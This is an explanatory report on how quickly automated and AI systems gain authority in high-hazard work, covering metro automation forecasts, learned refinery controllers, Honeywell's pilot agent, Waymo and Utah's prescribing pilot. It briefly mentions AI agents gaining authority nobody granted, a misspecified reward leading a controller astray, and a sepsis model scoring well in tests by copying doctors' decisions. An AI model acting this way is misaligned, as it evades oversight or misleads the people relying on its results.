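UITP put the unattended share of the world's metro length at 6 per cent in 2013 and 11 per cent in 2023. The log-odds of that share rose from −2.75 to −2.09, or 0.066 a year. If the share follows a logistic curve, its log-odds will keep rising at that rate, and it would reach half $2.09/0.066\approx32$ years after 2023, in about 2055, which is 74 years after the first driverless lines opened in Japan. A logistic curve can be fitted exactly to any two such points, so the fit is no evidence that metros will follow one.

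| Data | Half of metro length unattended in |
|---|---|
| Rounded shares, 6% in 2013 and 11% in 2023 | 2055 |
| Fastest growth the rounding allows, 5.5% to 11.5% | 2048 |
| Slowest growth the rounding allows, 6.5% to 10.5% | 2064 |
| Kilometres instead of rounded shares, 2013 and 2023 | 2054 |
| Kilometres, 2013 and 2020 | 2104 |
| Kilometres, 2020 and 2023 | 2037 |
| A narrower count's 9% in 2023, with 6% in 2013 | 2076 |
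| Recent openings in China and Riyadh added, 2013 to 2025 | 2046 |

Rounding could have moved the forecast date by 16 years, but UITP also gives lengths in kilometres, which mostly remove that error: 662 km out of 10,922 in 2013 and 2,279 km out of 20,453 in 2023. The choice of years matters far more, because growth was slow until 2020 and rapid afterwards. A forecast using data only up to 2020 would have put the date in the next century.

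The date also depends on how much of the world's metro length can ever run unattended. If the limit is 80 per cent, half will run unattended by 2057 instead of 2054. If the limit is below half, that point is never reached. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following logistic curves once the measure includes how heavily people use them. Metro length leaves out use, since a kilometre counts the same whether trains pass every two minutes or every twenty. UITP's share of carriages, which comes a little closer to measuring use, gives a halfway date of 2050, and its share of lines gives 2059.

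The 9 per cent figure comes from a count by UITP and Roland Berger, reported in Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. Definitions differ even more for China. RATP Dev puts the country's automated metro at about 1,000 km in 2025, while the China Association of Metros (CAMET) counted 1,828 km of GoA4 line at the end of that year in *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026). CAMET's total includes some suburban and rubber-tyred lines, but these are too short to explain most of the gap.

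### How far China moves the date

*Overview of Urban Rail Transit Operations in Chinese Mainland China in 2024* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese cities opened 409 km of unattended metro in 2024. CAMET reports another 450 km in 2025. With Riyadh's 176 km, these lines would raise UITP's 2023 total to about 3,300 km by the end of 2025. If the world's whole network grew by 1,000 km a year, close to its recent pace, the unattended share reached nearly 15 per cent by then. On these figures, the share would reach half in about 2046, nine years earlier than on the rounded figures. The UITP and Roland Berger study's forecast of slightly more than 3,400 km by 2030 now looks too low.

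The logistic curve ignores how the share can actually rise. Cities seldom close metro lines, and UITP expected conversions to provide less than 7 per cent of the growth in unattended length up to 2028. Most of the increase has to come from new lines. Suppose no old line converts and the world's network keeps growing by 1,054 km a year, as it did between 2020 and 2023. If a share $s$ of the new length is unattended, reaching half by 2055 requires

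$$\frac{2{,}279+1{,}054\times32\,s}{20{,}453+1{,}054\times32}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx0.74.$$

Every year from 2024, nearly three-quarters of new metro length would have to run unattended. Between 2020 and 2023, about a third did. In 2019, UITP predicted that unattended lines would make up 48 per cent of the length in planning and construction by 2022.

China is approaching the required level. Unattended lines made up 55 per cent of the metro length it opened in 2024 and 64 per cent in 2025. The share was 76 per cent in the first half of 2026, or 90 of 118 km, according to CAMET's *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026). Six months is a small sample, and the rest of the world would have to build a similar share of unattended lines. If only half of new metro length were unattended, the total share could never reach half without conversions. Guangzhou converted its existing Line 7 to fully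 automatic running in December 2024, but such conversions would have to become far more common to change this result.

Even a forecast of 2055 therefore depends on a large change in what cities build. Meeting the 2037 date would require more new unattended track than all construction worldwide could supply at its recent rate, unless many old lines are converted.

### How long other technologies took

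Economists have measured the spread of technologies in general, from steamships to mobile phones. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies. Fink and colleagues extended this research to 31 technologies, including electric cars and mobile networks, and found an average of 41 years. Because these studies share much of their data and method, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

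The economists' average of 41 to 45 years measures something different from the 41 years that unattended lines have spent below half of the world's metro length. The economists count the years from a technology's invention to its adoption by a country, which can come long before half of the possible users there have it. The nearest equivalent for metros is the number of cities with at least one unattended line. By 2023, 60 of the 202 cities with metros had one.

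The averages also conceal wide variation. In an earlier version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 per cent. A forecast should therefore depend much more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues' averages range from two years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships.

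Some of the shorter lags belong to technologies that can kill people when they go wrong. Oxygen steelmaking took an average of 14 years to reach a country, kidney transplants 14 and heart surgery 13. Passenger aviation took 28. These figures suggest that danger alone does not make a technology slow to spread. But we can learn little from them about the attendance clock, because a surgeon who adopts a new operation still performs it, whereas a handover removes a person's control.

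Newer technologies have spread faster. Across the whole sample, the lag fell by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention, halving every 62 years. In advanced economies it fell by 0.7 per cent a year, halving in about a century. Fink and colleagues found a decline of 5.7 per cent a year for inventions since 1990, but their only examples are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Each generation could reuse masts, customers and companies from the one before, whereas a railway often has to rebuild its platforms before it can run trains without drivers.

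### The failures that are missing

The estimate of about ten years for development rests on a small sample and, more seriously, includes only tasks whose automation eventually entered service. The record contains many attempts that went wrong, such as International Paper's first mill computers, the early collision-avoidance systems and the VC10's automatic landing, but few have usable start and end dates.

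Kahneman's colleague estimated that about 40 per cent of comparable curriculum teams never finished. If projects to automate dangerous work failed as often, the eight finished cases would come from about 13 attempts. If the failures are ranked as taking longest, the median attempt is the seventh shortest, which took at least 25 years. The median for the successes alone is about ten years. Nobody knows the real failure rate, and curriculum teams are a distant comparison, but even a moderate number of failures missing from the record would lengthen the estimate considerably.

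The economists' figures have the same bias. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so inventions that never spread could not lengthen the average.

Start dates cause smaller errors. Dating automatic landing from the airline orders of 1959 instead of the government research of 1945 lowers the median development time from between ten and eleven years to eight. Dating AutoHaul from the 1990s, when Rio Tinto first considered automation, raises the median to about 14 years. Treating the British Railways Board's 1964 statement about main-line automation as the start of a serious project, which Thameslink completed in 2018, would add a case of 54 years.

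Some cases also share causes. Kobe and Osaka used similar technology, and Monsanto tried direct digital control because it had heard of ICI's project. The twelve cases therefore provide less information than twelve independent cases would.

Ten years is still a reasonable starting estimate for the development of a well-funded project that already looks likely to work. If a proposal could easily fail, the forecaster should first estimate the chance that it will reach service at all, and use the ten-year estimate only for the case where it does.

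## What authority do AI systems hold in high-hazard work today?

Learned controllers now run parts of several refineries and chemical plants. They move valves or change set points while operators watch, without anyone approving each action. AI agents hold much less authority. The most prominent industrial case, at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, was still a pilot in August 2026. In nuclear power plants, grid control rooms and air traffic control, AI mostly finds information, makes forecasts or gives advice.

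The table shows the main cases in which AI acts by itself. A dash means that the companies' announcements give no details.

| System | What it may do alone | What limits it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials' column controller, Japan | Move two valves | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks | Plant operators |
| ENEOS's crude oil controller, Japan | Move 13 valves | – | – |
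| Aramco's gas-treatment controllers, Saudi Arabia | Run the core of one unit | The plant's existing safety functions | – |
| Imubit's refinery controllers | Change set points every few minutes | Ranges set by the plant's engineers | Plant operators |
| Honeywell's agent at Borouge, Abu Dhabi | Correct abnormal situations, in a pilot | – | – |
| Waymo's cars, California | Carry passengers on city streets | A ban from freeways | Waymo and the state |
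| Nolla Health's prescriber, Utah | Prescribe for acne after its first 100 patients | A short list of treatments | The state, which approved the pilot |

### ENEOS Materials

The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves there about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam, and a sudden change in the weather could upset the balance. Conventional controllers, including predictive ones, had not solved the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, reports that ENEOS Materials chose the task for this reason, because it did not want to replace controllers that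 already worked well.

Yokogawa trained the new controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that score best. A simplified score for this column might be

$$r=-(L-L^*)^2-c\,S,$$

where $L$ is the liquid level, $L^*$ is its target, $S$ is the amount of fresh steam and $c$ sets how much steam matters. Suppose one setting leaves the level 2 cm off target and uses 10 units of steam, while another leaves it 3 cm off and uses 4 units. If $c$ is 0.5, the first scores −9 and the second −11, so the controller learns to prefer the first. If $c$ is 1, the scores are −14 and −13, and it learns to prefer the second. An engineer who chooses $c$ badly will get a controller that does the wrong thing very efficiently. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which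 developed the method with Yokogawa, called the design of the score the key to reinforcement learning.

The method dates from 2018. Yokogawa tried it on three connected water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated plant in 2020. The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers built a simulator of the column so that the controller's early errors would happen there. The refining trade magazine PTQ (2025) reports that in other simulations the method learned to control a process stably within about 30 rounds.

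According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers next ran the controller on records of past operation to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and then on live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The engineers trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.

For the next six months the controller worked in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. If the controller made recommendations as often as the operators had adjusted the valves, operators would have reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. Control Global does not report what share they rejected, which would be the most useful figure for anyone planning a similar trial.

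On 17 January 2022 the engineers gave the controller direct control of the column. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. The same trained model had kept working while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. According to ENEOS Materials, by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems traced to the model.

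The controller never had free use of the valves, because engineers surrounded it with rule-based limits. The simplest kind of limit replaces the position the controller asks for, $u_{\text{AI}}$, with

$$u=\min\bigl(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\,u_{\text{AI}})\bigr).$$

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. If a valve's permitted range is 40 to 60 per cent open and the controller's output is 75, the valve goes to 60. This limit cannot prevent a position that is inside the range but wrong for the conditions. The plant therefore kept its alarms and its interlocks, which block or stop an operation when conditions are unsafe, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional control.

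The test results alone could not have justified removing those barriers. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover rule out only a rate above about one in 280 hours. Four years, or about 35,000 hours, lowers that limit to roughly one in 12,000 hours. Even the lowest safety integrity level for continuous control would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the column would have to run for another 30 years without one.

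ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The companies measured this themselves, and the figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not the plant's whole consumption.

Yokkaichi also provides a measured time on site from an actual installation, which the older record lacks. It was six months, compared with the "days or weeks" of printed advice in Phister's 1959 sales plan. The project took about 17 months to reach closed loop and two years and seven months to reach formal adoption, close to the time Texaco needed at Port Arthur. Learning from data did not make this handover unusually fast or slow.

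### Crude oil and natural gas

Another learned controller, at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, has a much larger task than controlling two valves on one column. ENEOS and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo software company, began working on AI for plant operation in 2018. Their first system at Kawasaki has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023).

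In January 2024 they gave a second system control of a crude distillation unit, which carries out the first major step in refining oil. ENEOS (2024) reported that the system monitors 24 key factors, using up to 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves at once. It also keeps the unit steady when the refinery switches from one crude oil to another, which disturbs the whole unit. The company found the system more stable and efficient than manual operation but gave no figures in that announcement. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both systems as in regular operation.

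Saudi Aramco has deployed Yokogawa's method at its Fadhili gas plant, in the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes an introduction in three phases, each covering more of the unit. In early results, the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, fell by 10 to 15 per cent, and electricity use fell by around 5 per cent. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced those figures. They also reported much less manual intervention by operators, so operators still intervened sometimes.

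Yokogawa calls the Fadhili programs "AI agents", a common reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. They are learned controllers, because each works with a fixed set of measurements and valves. A count of industrial "AI agents" based on company announcements would include these programs and make agents seem far more established than they are.

### AI optimisation in refineries

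Other learned controllers work one layer up, choosing set points for conventional controllers that move the valves. The American software company Imubit sells the most widely used kind. Imubit's *Customers and results* claims more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide and over seven years of closed-loop operation, so the first would date from around 2019. Yokogawa described the 2022 test at Yokkaichi as a world first. The two claims can both be true because Yokogawa's was about AI that directly changes the valve positions of a chemical plant.

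Imubit trains a neural network on years of a unit's operating records, then uses it to simulate the unit while training a controller. The network replaces the expensive physical model behind a conventional real-time optimiser. Buenemann (2025), who works for Imubit, writes that one controller went through millions of simulated trials before it ran a kiln for petroleum coke, a solid by-product of refining. The project took less than six months from concept to closed loop and required no extra staff. The simulator's accuracy depends on the records, however, and it will be least reliable in conditions that rarely appear in them, which is a practical reason to hold the controller to ranges that the plant's engineers have set.

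One of Imubit's controllers runs a hydrocracker, a unit that uses hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter fuels. Staff used to set the intensity of the reaction by hand from a weekly plan. The controller adjusts the feed and the reactor temperatures every ten minutes, or about 1,000 times a week, as prices and the condition of the catalyst change. Imubit puts the gain at $2 million to $4 million a year for each hydrocracker. Nobody could carefully review that many changes, so most of the value depends on letting the controller act without approval. Phister made the same argument about printed advice in 1959.

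As with older optimisers, some of Imubit's best results came without closed-loop control. At one refinery, engineers used a learned model to find out why deposits kept blocking a furnace, and the furnace's downtime fell by a third.

The published gains are less precise than they look. Buenemann reports that the coke kiln used 15 to 20 per cent less natural gas per ton. Imubit's website gives a saving of 15 to 30 per cent for a closely similar project at Oxbow, a coke producer. At the Swedish refiner Preem, which began working with Imubit in 2025, lower emissions and fuel use are still listed as aims.

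Imubit's controllers usually start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the recommendations with their own judgement, according to a PTQ article by an Imubit consultant (2026). The company then retrains the models periodically to include new data and equipment. After each retraining, the controller's earlier record is weaker evidence of how it will perform.

Operators can take over at any time, and how long the controller stays on depends on their opinion of it. The Big West refinery in Utah wanted learned controllers across its whole site, but began with a simple one on a single tower. Operators could follow its reasoning and saw the tower improve within a day or two (PTQ, 2025). Buenemann advises building controllers that can tolerate a local fault, since the failure of one small unit could otherwise disengage the controller for a whole group of units.

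The count of more than 100 controllers roughly matches the number of large conventional optimisers that refineries had worldwide, but is far below the 4,600 predictive controllers that vendors had installed by 1999. It comes from a vendor, so it does not show how many of the controllers are switched on today.

### Honeywell's agent at Borouge

The clearest industrial test of something closer to an AI agent took place at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where Borouge makes plastics. Borouge and Honeywell announced their partnership in June 2025 and ran trials that year on a plant in live production. In August 2026, Ford (2026) wrote in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that the agent had found and corrected abnormal situations by itself with minimal operator oversight. Ford, who works for Honeywell, describes this as closed-loop operation but also calls it a pilot. It therefore does not yet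 count as a handover in the sense used for Texaco or Rio Tinto, which requires the system to be in ordinary service.

Honeywell calls the system an agent but does not explain how it works. The announcements do not mention a language model, list the commands the system could issue, or report how often operators stepped in. If the system can only choose among a few prepared responses, it is more like the controller at Yokkaichi than like an agent that plans its own steps.

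The pilot's reported gains are mostly projections. In January 2026, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* reported that the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, cut downtime by 20 per cent and cut operating costs by up to 15 per cent. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* left out the word "potential" and presented the same numbers as trial results. Neither Honeywell nor Borouge has published before-and-after measurements to support them.

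Honeywell (2026) introduced a product based on this work, Experion Cognition, in June and planned to begin selling it between July and September. The one measured figure it gave was from several pilots, in which the system predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes before they happened. That could be enough time to prevent an upset, but the figure does not measure how many warnings were false.

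False warnings matter more once a system acts on them. Suppose that trouble is developing in one of every 100 ten-minute periods, and that the agent detects 90 per cent of real cases but also reacts in 5 per cent of the quiet periods. The share of its interventions that respond to real trouble is then

$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.15.$$

The agent would intervene without cause more than five times for every justified intervention. An operator can ignore a false warning, but an agent that controls the process directly would disturb normal operation each time it acted on one. These numbers are invented, and Honeywell's actual figures may be much better, but a plant owner would need to see those figures before giving the agent more authority.

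Elsewhere, Honeywell's assistant only advises. One of the pilot projects took place at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the town where Texaco first let a digital computer control a process in 1959. The software there predicts alarms up to ten minutes ahead and suggests responses, and operators decide what to do.

Honeywell has been just as cautious with office buildings, where a mistake would usually be less dangerous. In October 2026 it launched Forge Cognition, which uses AI agents to coordinate heating, cooling, security and power. The product has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the company had not switched on the autonomous mode. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expected people to stay in the loop for "probably next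 two to three years", after which customers would decide. He also said he would not deploy the agents without Honeywell's conventional control system in place.

In the first test building, Nvidia's headquarters in California, 90 to 95 per cent of the security alarms had been false. Honeywell says its agents cut unnecessary alerts from the building's management system by up to 90 per cent. Operators can open each alarm and mark whether they agree with the agent's decision. The agents also identified potential energy savings of close to 10 per cent, which the building had not yet achieved.

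Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, argues that people need this help because plants have become too complicated to follow. He estimates that hospitals, data centres and refineries run themselves "maybe 95%" of the time and leave the exceptions to a person (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Bainbridge thought operators would become worst at handling those exceptions, and the Borouge agent was meant to handle them. Yet in April 2026 Kapur said Honeywell would probably build systems that were "more augmented and less autonomous".

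### Nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly, but they use it to look things up. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which it developed with the industry's main research, safety and trade bodies (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). IEEE Spectrum wrote that AI had been offered for operations at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and accepted at most of them (quoted in Slashdot, *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026).

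AI used in nuclear plant "operations" may only help staff find documents. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes how staff struggle to find the right document among decades of operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance. An assistant can still cause harm by finding the wrong procedure, but a person has to read the procedure and carry it out.

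Conventional protection systems shut a reactor down without operator approval, but US rules have long reserved a power reactor's controls, including those that set its power level, for licensed operators. In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University in Indiana reported the first American experiment to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, according to *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026). Purdue's machine is a small research reactor, and automatic power control does not require AI, so the experiment is at most an early step towards AI control of a power station.

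### Power grids, railways and air traffic control

Electricity grids already depend on closed-loop control, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Conventional software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and relays disconnect a faulty line before a person could react. In the control room, learned models mainly forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Equipment makers have also begun to include models that predict changes in the grid's frequency. CISA and its partner agencies class these models as AI for operators to consult. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which learned controllers reroute power on a simulated network.

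AI has more authority at the edges of the grid than in its control room. Tesla sells software that uses machine learning to trade electricity from large batteries. The software also charges or discharges the batteries to match its trades. The grid's operators still set the market rules and can direct the batteries in an emergency. A poor trade normally costs the battery's owner money but doesn't cause a blackout, which helps explain why trading was easier to hand over than control-room work.

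The machines with the most authority on railways are the trains of unattended metros and of Rio Tinto's ore railway, which follow programmed rules. Learned systems mostly inspect track or predict when parts will fail. In 2018, Siemens demonstrated a tram in Potsdam, Germany, that used cameras, radar and laser sensors to avoid obstacles, with a driver aboard. No railway is known to let a learned system drive passengers in regular service without a driver or attendant watching.

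In air traffic control, software still only advises. In Britain, the air traffic company NATS and the Alan Turing Institute have trained AI agents to direct aircraft in a digital copy of the country's airspace, but this research gives the agents no authority over real flights. In the United States, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop on 13 November 2026 after some radar feeds failed. An AI controller would have lost the same feeds as the human controllers. Lichtenberg reports that officials were focusing on a contractor's network upgrade that had flooded routers with connection attempts, though they had not confirmed the cause.

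### Waymo and the freeway ban

Outside these industries, driverless cars already operate unattended among the public. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026). No learned controller in a refinery has nearly as large an operating record.

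On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

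The ban is consistent with the safety record. A good average over 270 million miles can include poor behaviour in a rare situation, and most of those miles were probably on city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. California responded by removing authority for one set of conditions. A refinery can do the same with a controller that works well in steady operation but badly when the crude oil changes.

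Waymo's cars can also stop at the roadside while the company's staff deal with the problem. The ban covers freeways, where stopping, the cars' main safeguard, is much less safe than on a quiet street.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has set out in advance how an AI system will gain authority to prescribe. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

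The handover therefore comes at the 101st patient. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence; after 500 without one, it would be below 0.6 per cent. Error rates near these limits would be too high for a furnace, but they are easier to accept here because the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and most mistakes would be mild and reversible.

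The numbers also make the decision easy to check. ENEOS Materials spent six months in advisory mode and then relied on the judgement of its engineers and operators, so an outsider can't tell what result would have kept it in that mode. A published threshold would make that clear, although a count of cases is only useful if the early ones are as difficult as the later ones.

### The rules that apply

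On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published advice on AI in industrial control. They advise plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also say that any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. In their view, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can produce plausible but false answers.

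The agencies also say that predictive models usually work close to the equipment, while language models and agents mostly work in business systems, on data exported from the plant. They recommend that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. An agent set up this way can analyse data from a furnace but can't operate its valve.

The controller at Yokkaichi would satisfy much of this advice, since it has limits, a fallback and operators who can stop it. But it acts without approval for months at a time, which the agencies want owners to restrict. The advice is not legally binding.

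The binding rules for chemical plants mostly predate learned controllers and don't mention AI. Under US workplace safety law, a company that handles large amounts of dangerous chemicals must assess and document changes to a process's technology or procedures before making them. Replacing an operator's adjustments with a learned controller would ordinarily count as such a change. But the company does the assessment itself and normally doesn't need a regulator's approval. Airlines and railways usually need approval, which may be one reason learned controllers reached chemical plants first.

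The European Union's AI Act will add duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, this category covers AI used as a safety component in, for example, gas or electricity supply. An optimiser that leaves protection to a conventional shutdown system may fall outside it. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Aircraft and trains come mainly under their own safety laws, so their regulators will decide how much of the Act's approach to adopt.

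## Will AI agents keep to the old pace?

The engineering part of a handover will probably go faster for AI agents than it did for earlier machines, at least in plants where software already controls the valves. There is much less reason to expect operators to leave sooner or whole industries to convert sooner. Agents may also gain authority nobody decided to give them, because people stop checking their advice.

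### The "normal technology" debate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow pace in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because a new method has no effect until companies turn it into products and people change how they work. They argue that safety slows this further in high-stakes work. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

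One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. A sepsis-detection tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could partly copy the doctor's diagnosis.

Self-driving cars show how safety slows learning. The game program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road testing only a little beyond the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said this process is delayed because developers have to wait for the data and because people may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold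 even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The histories of autoland and driverless metros fit this view well. The list of 50 uses is weaker support because it covers decisions about people. A wrong prediction about a prisoner may take years to show up, whereas a furnace's thermometer can reveal a bad decision within minutes. Learned controllers have also gone into use faster than the list suggests. Yokogawa's method dates from 2018 and was running a chemical plant's distillation column by January 2022.

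The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress. The group argues that they looked at the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital arranging it. The group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots or rebuilt factories, but expects AI to help overcome those barriers.

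The two sides are partly describing different processes, development and diffusion. The boldest company does set the pace of development, as Texaco did, but the pace of diffusion also depends on more cautious owners. The doctors' example also concerns advice rather than control. Doctors and refinery operators can consult a chatbot without asking anyone, but they need permission to connect it to a pump.

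Bold adopters can also set themselves back. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Cruise, a self-driving company that expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Fast and slow S-curves look much alike in their early years, so a slow start for agents in refineries would not confirm that they were following the old pace.

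Another objection is that AI might learn new work quickly. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that each advance must wait until the previous one is widely used. That might not hold if an AI that became extremely good at one kind of work gained general skills it could use elsewhere with little feedback. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need decades.

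Faster learning would shorten development, but the owner would still need proof that the agent was safe. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because millions of drivers with similar eyes, reflexes and fear of crashing have already shown roughly how such people drive. There is no comparable population of similar agents to show how a new one will behave.

### What differs this time

The table gives the likely effect of each difference on the four clocks. A dash means little or no effect.

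| Difference from earlier machines | Development | Attendance | Diffusion | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valves and networks are already digital | Shorter | – | Shorter | – |
| One model serves many tasks and updates cheaply | Shorter | – | Shorter | – |
| AI speeds up engineering and checking | Shorter | – | Slightly shorter | Slightly shorter |
| Errors are hard to bound | Longer | Longer | Longer | Longer |
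| Models change between approval and use | – | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| Many sites share one flaw | – | Longer | Longer | – |
| Agents become harder to monitor | Longer | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| Attackers can manipulate inputs | Longer | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| People approve advice by habit | Shorter in practice | – | Shorter in practice | Shorter in practice |

Digital equipment helps most in process plants. Paris had to fit platform doors before it could remove its drivers, but software can already change any set point in a modern refinery's control system. An agent needs a data connection and permission to use it, so the owner doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. But owners may be slow to give permission, as some airlines were slow to switch on automatic collision avoidance.

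A general AI model could also remove some of the costs that held back real-time optimisers, which needed an expensive model of each plant and a specialist team to maintain it. If an agent could build and maintain the plant model, smaller plants could afford an optimiser too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that what an agent learns in one organisation will transfer easily to another, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and companies may not want to share sensitive data. An agent that has mastered one refinery might still need the next one's operators to teach it details such as which pump sticks in cold weather.

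Easy updates also help, since a developer can fix a fault once and send the correction to every site. But writing a fix often takes less time than the rest of the process. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, even though the main remedy was new software.

### Does faster AI research shorten approval?

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up technical work comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

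Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

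METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But an AI company can run most of its experiments on its own computers, whereas a plant has to wait for maintenance shutdowns, for the seasons to change and for operators to gain confidence.

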